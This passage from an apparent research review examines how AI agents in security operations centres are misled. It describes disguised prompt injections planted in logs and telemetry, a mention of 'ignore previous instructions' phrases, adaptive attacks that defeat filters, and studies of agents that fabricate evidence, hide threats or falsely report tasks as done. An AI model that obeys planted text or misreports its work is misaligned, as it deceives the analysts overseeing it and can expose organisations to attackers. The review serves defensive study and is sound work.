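Two features of the experiment probably helped the attacker. The applications had no real faults, so there was no true explanation for the models to find instead of the planted one. The models also dated from August 2024 and April 2025, and Canale's results with Gemini 4 suggest that newer models may be harder to mislead. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a current SOC, though the mechanism would work the same way there. Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to transfer to SOC agents, which read similar logs and alerts, but did not test any.

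### Ordinary injections fail, and detectors miss the disguised one

To test whether the disguise mattered, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanation with ten standard injection texts, such as an order to ignore previous instructions or a claim to be the system's developer. They ran each text three times on the combination that had been easiest to attack, the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o, and none succeeded. In about 54% of the runs the agent recognised the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures. In most of the others it ignored the text.

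This result fits the pattern in the verdict tests, where cover stories worked but direct instructions had little effect. When the target is an agent that makes repairs, the cover story includes a task for the agent to carry out.

Detectors trained on injection attacks missed most of the disguised texts. Pasquini and colleagues ran three such detectors on every line the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the disguised texts, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, flagged 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text. These detectors look for signs of an attempt to redirect a model, and a sentence about an outdated web server contains few such signs. Whether the sentence is harmful depends on facts outside it, including whether the diagnosis is true and who controls the recommended software source.

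Pasquini and colleagues also propose a defence, AIOpsShield, which replaces outsiders' text in the telemetry with neutral labels before the agent reads it.

### The agent makes the false diagnosis more convincing

The agents often made the attacker's story more convincing. In the web server example, the planted text mentioned no version number, but the agent looked up the exact version running on the target and reported that it was outdated, lacked the necessary encryption support, and was causing the errors. The version number was correct, but the rest of the diagnosis was false.

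An outside attacker would often struggle to supply internal details such as a version number, but the agent has access to them and adds them when explaining its conclusion. A reviewer who checks the version number will find it correct and may then trust the whole report, even though a correct version number doesn't show that the old version caused the errors.

An experienced engineer could have spotted the mistake in this case. A "404" error means the server received a request but could not find the page, whereas a failure to agree on encryption would normally have stopped the connection before any request reached the server. A reviewer with a long queue might not consider this, particularly when the report looks thorough and the proposed upgrade seems routine.

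Pasquini and colleagues argue that the added details make a false remedy more likely to pass both human and automated review. They did not show the reports to human reviewers, so the size of the effect is unknown. The risk is greatest where a reviewer approves actions after reading only the agent's summary. The summary restates the attacker's claim in a professional tone and may omit the odd log entry that contained the original text.

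### A blocked request that carries the attack

Security tools also pass outsiders' text to agents. In August 2026 Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated an attack that uses this route, which it calls Ghostjacking. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the version that uses Cloudflare's web firewall. The attacker writes a fake security scanner finding in a text field of a request that the firewall is certain to block. The firewall blocks the request and logs it, including the fake finding.

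Later, an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent had permission to read the firewall's log through one connection and to change Cloudflare settings through another. It accepted the fake finding and tried to fix it by changing the domain's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to send traffic. This sent the company's web and email traffic to a domain the attacker controlled. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reported the issue as resolved.

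The firewall worked correctly throughout, and an investigator needs the attacker's text in the log. The attack requires both a log that records this text accurately and an agent that can read the log and change the DNS records.

Tenet reports that the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Sonnet 4.6. This is a vendor's laboratory result, and the press accounts don't give the number of trials. If Tenet ran only ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The accounts also don't compare different models, so we can't tell from this result whether the attack would have failed against a stronger one.

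Tenet demonstrated related attacks on two other services. Datadog, which monitors software, uses a key that websites expose to their visitors, so an attacker can copy the key and send a false alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it read the alert, ran the attacker's command and leaked cloud credentials. At Sentry, which collects error reports from applications, an agent called Seer read a false report and presented the attacker's remedy as its own conclusion. A coding agent that trusted Seer received this conclusion and ran the attacker's code.

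The Sentry case resembles Santos-Grueiro's, in which planted phrases looked like independent findings after several tools had repeated them. The second agent in the Sentry case had even less chance of spotting the problem because it received Seer's analysis, which no longer looked like a report from a stranger.

An attacker can also refine the text of an attack before using it. Tenet had one AI session write the attack and a separate session act as the target. Each time the target refused, its explanation revealed what kind of wording it would accept, and the attacking session revised the text until the target complied. Anyone can do the same with a rented commercial coding agent.

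### How many organisations are exposed, and what the suppliers did

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. This appears to be based on the shares of those companies that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%), but a customer is exposed only if it has also connected an agent with the necessary permissions. SC Media gives a more useful number: at least 48 organisations have a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six in the Fortune 500. That is a minimum because Tenet could count only the set-ups it found.

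Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. Tenet says that everything that could be fixed was fixed before the August presentation, and that the three companies acknowledge they can't fix the underlying weakness on their side. The press accounts don't quote any of the companies directly. Anthropic fixed a separate flaw that Tenet found in Claude Desktop, but that fix doesn't address the poisoned logs.

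More is known about Sentry's response to an earlier version of the attack, which Tenet called Agentjacking. Sentry accepts error reports from anyone who has a website's public identifier, because visitors' browsers must be able to send them. Sentry added a content filter after Tenet's report of 3 June, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026). An attacker might be able to get past the filter just by rewording the false remedy in the fake error report.

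Tenet reports that in its Agentjacking tests, AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran its test code after reading false error reports. Forkast gives a success rate of 85%. If Tenet's report is accurate, agents in real working environments acted on text from an outsider. However, the test code came from researchers rather than attackers, and the figures come from Tenet, which sells a remedy.

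### Investigating a compromised computer

The attackers so far started with no access. An attacker who already controls one computer can use an agent to reach others, because a SOC usually sends its investigative tools to a computer it finds compromised. Nakajima, who works on incident response at the Japanese IT company NTT DATA, tested this in *The Dark Side of Autonomy* for the Black Hat Asia 2026 conference.

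The agent in his tests used Velociraptor, a tool that collects forensic evidence from many computers and can run commands on them. The attacker controlled one Windows computer and hid text in the details of a scheduled task, a program that Windows starts at set times. Investigators often check these tasks because malware uses them to keep running after a restart. The text imitated the end of the data record and the start of a message from a security administrator, so that the model would mistake it for instructions.

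Nakajima demonstrated that the agent could hide the malicious task and report that it had found no threat. It could mislead the analyst by calling a legitimate Windows task malicious and inventing reasons. It could also use Velociraptor's privileges for the attacker, running commands with higher rights on the first computer, moving to a connected Linux computer and sending data out. Nakajima found that planted requests to misuse these privileges worked better when they looked like a normal part of the investigation.

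The attacker began with limited control of one computer and used an agent that had strong rights on many. Nakajima notes that Velociraptor's ordinary investigator role is usually enough for forensic work and would have blocked the harmful commands. That role would not have stopped the agent from hiding evidence or blaming a harmless task, because both require only the right to read and report.

He measured success rates only for hiding the malicious task. He tested four models with four versions of the analyst's request, running 50 trials of each combination, or 800 in total. The table shows the share of trials in which the agent hid the task.

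| Analyst's request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output format | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

How often a model hid the task depended heavily on how the analyst worded the request. Qwen3-235B nearly always hid it when the request was casual, but never when the request demanded a fixed output format. Nakajima attributes the difference to the format and describes the rate with a fixed format as roughly zero for all models, although gpt-oss-120B still hid the task in 6 of its 50 trials.

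The output format may not fully explain the difference. The structured request also told the model to look for specific warning signs, such as unusual file paths, while the casual one asked for a quick impression in one sentence. A list of things to check may make a model harder to distract, whatever format it answers in. In Pandey and Bhujang's results, restricting the output even made false claims of authority more effective against their classifier.

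Plain instructions worked much better in Nakajima's tests than in those by Pasquini and colleagues. The two studies used different models, and Nakajima's text also imitated the structure of the surrounding data, so it is hard to say which difference mattered more. Two of Nakajima's four models had weights that anyone can download, and the other two were from Google's cheaper Flash range. Nakajima considered downloadable models suitable for forensic work because they keep sensitive evidence off outside servers and can run on an isolated network. A team with the same privacy requirement can't assume that results from the strongest commercial models apply to its own agent.

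### Demonstrations and confirmed harm

Most of this evidence comes from people who built or chose their own targets. Pasquini and colleagues, Nakajima, and Park all used test systems, and Tenet's Cloudflare result is a laboratory demonstration. Mandiant's case and the Agentjacking tests are closer to real conditions because the assistants belonged to working organisations, but testers carried out both attacks.

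The criminal group UNC6780 has tried something similar, using prompt injection against coding assistants. It also stole AI service credentials and proprietary AI data, but Help Net Security's summary does not say whether the injections caused any of those thefts. None of these accounts identifies an organisation that lost data or control of a system because a criminal's ticket or alert misled its SOC agent.

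That is only limited reassurance, because such an attack can be hard to recognise afterwards. The agent uses valid credentials and approved tools, and Park notes that the audit log shows what look like routine operations. Brown adds that when an agent uses a person's credentials, it is hard to establish who was responsible for a change. If the Ghostjacking agent had worked under an analyst's login, the log would show the analyst changing the company's DNS records shortly after reviewing some blocked requests.

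## How do fabricated outputs arise, and how do they mislead an investigation?

An AI component can mislead an investigation even when an attacker wrote none of its input. It may cite a login that appears in no log, or report a repair that never happened. Four kinds of fabricated output matter most in a SOC.

| Kind | Example | Common origin |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | The agent cites a failed login at 02:14, but no log contains one | A tool returned nothing usable and the model filled the gap |
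| Invented outside fact | The agent gives the wrong number for a known vulnerability, or names a threat group without grounds | The model wrote from memory instead of looking the fact up |
| False report of action | The agent reports that it isolated a computer that is still on the network | The command failed, or started and never finished |
| Unsupported certainty | "No other computer was affected", after a search of only part of the logs | The search result was cut off or empty |

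A claim stated as certain without enough evidence is the hardest kind of fabrication to spot, because it may happen to be true. It still counts as fabricated, since nobody had checked enough evidence to know.

### Why a model guesses

A language model writes likely text, which may have no source. For example, vulnerability numbers follow a fixed format, a year and then a few digits, so a model that has read thousands of them can easily write another. But the training data may link a particular number to its flaw only once, or not at all.

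Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and grading make the problem worse by rewarding a guess over an admission of ignorance. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing, so a developer who tunes for the score ends up with a model that guesses. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average (0.1 − 0.9), and guessing would beat abstaining only above a 50% chance of being right. The second rule seems closer to conditions in a SOC, where an analyst who gets "I don't know" can run another search, but a confident wrong answer may end the investigation.

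*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises two other explanations. One is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right on every possible input, which would mean that a SOC can reduce fabrication but not eliminate it. The other is that developers train models on human ratings, and people prefer answers that agree with them. An analyst who asks "this is just the backup job, isn't it?" may get a yes for that reason alone. Larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but that ability may not carry over to incident reports, which are a much more open task.

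### When missing data looks like an answer

An agent receives only what its searches return, and its software often has to limit those results to fit the model's context window. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) capped the rows and characters that a query could return in its test environment. If a search matches 2,300 records and the tool passes on 500, the model can summarise those 500 accurately and still be wrong about the rest. Unless the tool reports that it cut the result, nothing in the output shows that records are missing.

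Splitting a long log can cause similar trouble. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) normally gave models preprocessed logs in pieces of 400 lines. With pieces of that size, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found all five simulated data thefts. Each found only two with 200-line pieces, and two or three with pieces larger than 400 lines. Five cases are too few to recommend a size, but the same model can evidently produce different results from the same log depending on where the software cuts it.

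In the extreme case, an agent's searches return nothing. One of the triage designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across all five designs, agents closed an alert 1,148 times without retrieving any records, and in 211 of those cases (18.4%) the alert was an attack. That is close to the share of attacks in the whole test, so an alert closed this way was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. The other 937 closures were correct, so closing alerts without any records can look harmless in an accuracy figure.

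Asking the same model to review its verdicts made them worse. One design changed 95 verdicts on review, 79 of which had been right before the change. In 74 of the 95 cases, the agent had retrieved no new records, so it had only reinterpreted the ones it already had.

### Failed tools and unfinished actions

Tools also fail, and an agent can then report the failure or make up a value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents made up a value, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool returned a clear error. Agents reported clear errors honestly and fabricated mainly when the reply looked normal and they had to infer the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut the rate by about a factor of ten.

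In a SOC, a reputation service might time out while checking an address, and its connector might return an ordinary reply with an empty score instead of an error. The agent may then invent evidence by reporting that the address has a clean reputation.

Agents sometimes answer without calling the tools a task requires. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required a missing tool. In 91 of 100 hand-checked cases where an agent went ahead anyway, it wrote a final answer without calling any of the required tools. Some of those answers were correct, perhaps because the tasks came from public datasets that the models had seen in training. A SOC's private logs are unlikely to be in anyone's training data, so an answer produced this way would not be based on those logs.

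False reports of action have a similar origin. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared what agents claimed with the actual state of the system on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents designed to explicitly declare a task finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures, with rates for individual models ranging from 13% to 89%. Some agents read the system's state, changed nothing and then declared the task complete.

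Coding agents make the same kind of claim about work they have partly done. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved. In 56 claims, the agent inferred a result from an intermediate step. One agent reported that a program "should start normally", although its test never ran the program's actual services.

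None of these studies used security tools, so the rates may not carry over, but an agent has many chances to make the same mistake during containment. For example, a management server may accept an order to isolate a computer but queue the order because the computer is not responding. If the agent reports the computer as isolated because the order was accepted, the analyst moves on while the attacker may still be using it.

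A false report of this kind is separate from the tool failure that precedes it. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around that distinction. Each of its 100 tasks fixes the failed result before the agent writes anything, so a grader can check whether the agent had evidence for each claim. Some versions add pressure from the user, much like that from a SOC manager who keeps asking whether a machine has been contained.

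### What investigation benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks test models on security investigations, but most of them count wrong answers without distinguishing a misreading from an invention.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) has 609 multiple-choice questions about malware that was run in a sandbox, an isolated test computer. Models answered 23% to 34% of them correctly. On questions about threat-intelligence reports, models that read images of the pages got 43% to 53% right. A question can have several right options, and a model must select all of them and no others to be marked correct. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would make up an event, because the model only chooses from a list. It also scores a blank answer the same as a wrong one, a practice that Kalai and colleagues object to.

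ExCyTIn-Bench comes closer to SOC work. Wu and colleagues staged eight attacks in a fictional company, and agents answered 589 questions by querying 57 tables of logs. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one earns partial credit for each intermediate finding it contains: 0.4 for the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 0.606, about twice GPT-4o's 0.293. That average includes partial credit, so Opus 4.5 answered at most 60.6% of the questions correctly. An account name that the agent invented gets the same score as one it copied from the wrong row.

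A newer benchmark, *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), examines the steps of an investigation as well as its answer. Six models had to reconstruct attacks in 69 scenarios and cite a record for every step. The best configuration got 39.6% of the 849 steps right. Much of the loss came from evidence that the models had found and then left out. GPT-5.5 retrieved 84.5% of the relevant evidence but cited only 61.9% in its final account. The smaller Llama 4 Scout retrieved 72.0% and cited 34.1%. The benchmark's software deletes any citation to a record the agent never saw, and drops a step if no citation remains. This is a sensible precaution in a product, but it means the scores don't show how often the models invented a source.

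*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) targets "alert parroting", where an agent rewords the alert and presents it as the result of an investigation. The researchers work for Amazon Web Services and tested their own agent on 794 cases. It recognised 97.1% of the real incidents, rejected 73.4% of the false alarms and made an average of 5.67 new findings per case. The model that graded the reports gave credit only for findings with concrete forensic evidence. These figures count supported findings, so a report with six of them and one invented finding could still score well.

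Anand and colleagues provide the best evidence that models don't invent much when they are given the right log. They tested five models on 51 scenarios. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the explanations, including its own, for attacks that the models had correctly found. It deducted points for details that contradicted the attack or were unrelated to it, and average scores for the four tasks ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5.

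The models' main fault was raising false alarms. In one part of the test, all five flagged every attack, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless log excerpts, while GPT-5 flagged 12. Anand and colleagues checked the models' reasoning against the logs for the 19 false alarms that at least four models shared. The facts the models cited were real, but in 18 of the 19 cases the models relied heavily on names. For example, a scheduled task called "clear_logs" ran a file whose name suggested deleting security archives, and GPT-5 inferred what the file did from its name.

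However, invented evidence is least likely to appear in shared errors, because several models would have to invent the same thing. The analysis of shared errors did not cover about 350 other false alarms that only one or two models raised.

### Do people make fewer mistakes?

Analysts also misread logs and overlook attacks, so a model's error rate means little without a human rate for comparison. A fair test would give analysts and the model the same cases and count the unsupported statements in each set of reports. No published study seems to have done this. Tsegai and colleagues cite research in which analysts missed attacks as alert volume rose and context stayed incomplete, but they give no human rate to compare with the agents' rate of 40.4% or more.

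According to *DeepFaith* (2026), Kramer and colleagues found that incident summaries written entirely by a language model often left out key details and introduced factual errors. They also found that summaries were more reliable when people took part. This partial comparison supports keeping people involved, but it doesn't show how well an analyst would do alone.

Human records also contain errors. Anand and colleagues took some of their scenarios from a public dataset and found that the attack times in its official timeline often differed from those in the logs by several seconds. Two of the researchers also independently rated 30 of the models' explanations. Their agreement was only moderate (weighted kappa of 0.409, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement expected by chance), though most of their scores were within one point of each other.

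### False findings in practice

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described attackers who used its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. SC Media notes that these errors are in tension with Anthropic's estimate that the AI worked 80% to 90% autonomously. Anthropic gives no error rate, but the case shows that fabricated outputs occur in real operations, including those run by attackers.

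The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, received false findings from outsiders. From 2019 it paid rewards for reports of security flaws, and people began to submit AI-generated reports. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* describes seven reports that arrived within 16 hours. Some identified real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. The project ended the rewards in January 2026.

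A bug bounty has the same incentive problem as the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because a correct report earns money and a false one has almost no downside for its sender. Maintainers, however, have to work through the code to show that a reported flaw isn't there. In a post that LWN's *Stenberg* quotes, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that some reports took "a long time to debunk" and that managing them took a serious mental toll.

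Stenberg asked people to declare their use of AI. According to LWN, a Linux news site, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account. He blames people more than the technology. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* adds that he knows of more than 100 good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections.

### One false statement in four records

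Curl's maintainers knew that a stranger had sent the report, but colleagues in a SOC can lose track of where a false statement came from as they copy it from one record to the next. The following incident is invented.

A laptop in the finance department downloads malware from an outside address. The SOC's agent searches for other computers that contacted the address. The search matches 2,300 records, but the tool returns only the first 500, all from the finance laptop. The results omit a computer in human resources that first appears in record 1,912.

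| Where the statement appears | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summary | "No other computer contacted the address." | The summary omits the 500-record limit |
| Ticket | "Scope: one computer." | The statement now carries an analyst's name, without the search behind it |
| Handover to the night shift | "Confirmed limited to one laptop." | "Confirmed" implies a check that nobody made |
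| Agent's stored notes | "Known address. Analysts ruled out spread." | The model's claim has become the analysts' finding |

The statement gains the most authority when it enters the ticket, because it then looks like an analyst's conclusion, which colleagues have good reason to trust. Before that, a reader can see that a model wrote it and can open the search. The statement also lowers the incident's priority, since an incident on one computer ranks below one that is spreading, so the night shift doesn't repeat the search. Accurate details elsewhere in the ticket, such as the laptop's name and the time of the download, make the false line more credible, as they did in the false diagnosis of the web server.

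On Friday, the computer in human resources raises an alert for the same address. The agent retrieves its stored notes, describes the alert as a leftover from a closed incident and recommends closing it. The analyst checks Tuesday's ticket and the handover, and both match the agent's account. But all three records come from the same incomplete search, so their agreement adds no evidence, just as several tools repeating one planted phrase added none in Santos-Grueiro's tests.

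Research on groups of agents makes this plausible. Tsegai and colleagues cite studies in which agents conformed to earlier responses and an early error spread through their shared context. Those studies covered general reasoning tasks, and how often this happens in SOC records is unknown. In the hypothetical SOC, if the analyst accepts the recommendation, the agent stores another note, and its next memory search returns two incidents in which analysts ruled out any spread.

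## Which designs limit the harm a misled model can do?

A team can make its model harder to mislead by adding filters, writing careful prompts or switching to a newer model. It can also assume that some attacks will succeed and restrict what a misled model can do. Filters and newer models help, but tests of both show why a SOC also needs the restrictions.

### Filters against attackers who adapt

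Developers usually test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and rewrite an attack until it gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in this way. In most of their automated attacks, a language model wrote an attack, software scored how well it worked, and the model used the score to write better versions. More than 500 people also tried to break defences by hand in an online competition.

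Two of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search did so more than 95% of the time. The marked log fields that Pandey and Bhujang tested are a defence of the same kind.

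Training the model on past attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign, a defence of this type, let through 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack. Zorz warns that a larger collection of attacks may only repeat the same one.

Separate detectors, which screen text before or after the model handles it, also failed. The search got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. One successful text claimed that company policy required staff to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. Because this reads like an office rule, a detector strict enough to flag it would also flag many harmless messages. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

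MELON checks for planted instructions by running the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the returned text probably caused it, not the user. The attack search still succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked. In one such attack, the planted text told the model to ignore the malicious request if it was only summarising.

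Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, the detector's confidence score. An outsider attacking a SOC would rarely have that feedback, so these rates don't predict how often a filter would fail there. But they do show that a near-zero failure rate on known attacks is weak evidence of safety. The researchers still recommend detectors as a limited part of a defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks. In a SOC, those attacks could include the comment that Talos found copied word for word into nine malicious scripts.

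### How well current models resist

Newer models resist planted instructions much better than older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists resistance to prompt injection among the model's largest safety gains, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives more recent results from Gray Swan, which tests AI models for safety. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

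| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
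| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The two sources may not describe exactly the same test, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to explain that way. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and the tracker found such models generally more vulnerable. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A SOC that keeps evidence on its own machines may have to choose among open-weight models, and would then depend more on the restrictions around the model.

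OpenAI uses a different measure. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. About 2.9% of indirect attacks, the kind a SOC's model mostly faces, succeeded.

The same model can also resist attacks much better in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

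In web browsing, safeguards around the model made a larger difference. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without them and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. These safeguards are part of the developer's product, so a SOC that builds its own agent on the same model has to check whether it gets them.

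A score of zero on a security test applies only to the attacks that were tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a coding agent that scored 0.00% in a commissioned test and then failed 60% to 80% of the time in a researcher's small sample of targeted attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, though PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks.

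The developers' tests mostly measure whether a model follows planted instructions, not whether it is misled by a cover story. In a SOC, a model that follows such instructions in 2% of tests could still classify disguised malware as harmless much more often.

### A low rate over many attempts

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time in Anthropic's tests and describes this as still a meaningful risk. One reason is that attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, the formula used for the ten support tickets gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and about a 50% chance in 69.

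An attack attempt takes very little effort. In one run against the test social network, Pasquini and colleagues' AIOpsDoom attack sent 120 requests and left its text in 29 telemetry records. An agent that reads those records together makes only one decision, but the attacker can try again the next day.

In practice, attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured success rates for an older model of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. (The 63% matches the result of the 1% example only by coincidence.) The formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within 100, so it overstates the effect of many repeated attempts. This is probably because nearly every version of an attack fails on some tasks, while on others one soon succeeds. The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a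 failure, so it could understate the success of an attacker who does.

A team can't know which attempt to mislead the model will succeed, so it has to decide in advance what a successful attempt could reach. The most direct way to limit the harm is to keep the attacker's text away from the model.

### Replacing outsiders' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues designed AIOpsShield for agents that find and repair faults in running software. It relies on the regular structure of telemetry. A log line for a failed login always has the same wording, apart from a few fields such as the time and the username. This makes it possible to identify in advance which fields an outsider can write.

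The first four steps take place before the agent goes into service:

1. **List the entrances.** A crawler explores the application and records every address and form that accepts input. The team adds any it missed.
2. **Plant a marker.** A second program sends faulty requests through all these entrances, with a unique word wherever an attacker could put text. It is the same software that carries out the AIOpsDoom attack.
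3. **Find the marker.** AIOpsShield searches all logs, metrics and traces for the word, including re-encoded versions of it. Any field that contains it is one that an outsider can write.
4. **Build templates.** For each affected type of record, AIOpsShield makes a template that separates the fixed wording from the changing fields and marks the unsafe ones. If the record has a strict format, software can do this alone. For looser log lines, a language model writes a matching pattern, and software tests it on records filled with random characters. A pattern that fails goes back to the model with an error message.
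5. **Replace the text.** When the agent requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and swaps the unsafe fields for neutral labels. A login failure for a "user" whose name is a planted repair instruction becomes a login failure for "User#12".

The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 40 errors. Analysts keep access to the original logs. The model that writes the patterns works only with the team's own test records, so an attacker cannot steer it.

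Setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel booking system and 132 for the online shop. The researchers then repeated the attacks that had succeeded in 90% of runs, and none worked. They had not adapted the attacks to the defence, so this was an easy test by the standard of Nasr and colleagues.

AIOpsShield's design is a stronger argument for it than that test. When a template removes a field, an attacker gains nothing by rewording the text in that field. An adaptive attacker has to find a field that the setup missed, or write text that the pattern fails to match. Pasquini and colleagues accept that both could happen and recommend checking the patterns by hand. A software update that adds a new log line could also open a gap until the team repeats the setup. AIOpsShield doesn't protect against text that arrives by another route, such as a malicious tool that someone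 has installed for the agent.

In tests with no attacker, AIOpsShield only slightly reduced the number of runs an agent completed. The agent attempted 12 tasks about faults, three times each. It completed 18 of the 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it.

### When the text is the evidence

Removing outsiders' text does little harm to performance only if that text is seldom needed to repair a fault. The 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a user missing from a database, and nothing a visitor typed would have helped to fix either. Pasquini and colleagues contrast these with tasks such as answering questions about a web page, which can't be done without the untrusted text.

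For a SOC alert about repeated failed logins, labels are probably enough, because the analyst needs to know how many accounts the attacker tried and from where. But in web attacks, phishing emails and malware files, the outsider's text is the evidence, and the model has little to judge without it.

Ordinary software can restore some of the lost information by describing the hidden text. It can detect that an address matches a known SQL injection pattern, or that a linked domain is four days old, and pass that to the model as a fixed value. The model will still miss anything the software wasn't written to check, such as a new way of asking for a password. A model can notice such things only if it reads the attacker's text.

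### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

One model can read the attacker's words while a different model controls the tools. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into a system called CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and explains how it works.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to check the links in a reported email and quarantine the email if any link leads to a known phishing site. A planning model receives only this request, never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the links, looks each one up, and quarantines the email if a lookup finds a match. A reading model, which has no tools, receives the email and returns the links. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, makes the tool calls, and stores the links as data.

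An instruction hidden in the email can mislead the reading model, but that model can only return a value. It can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before either model read the email.

A false value can still do damage. If the program sends a report to an address that the reading model extracted, an attacker might substitute their own address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and permitted recipients. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against written policies. A policy might forbid sending internal data to any address taken from an outsider's email.

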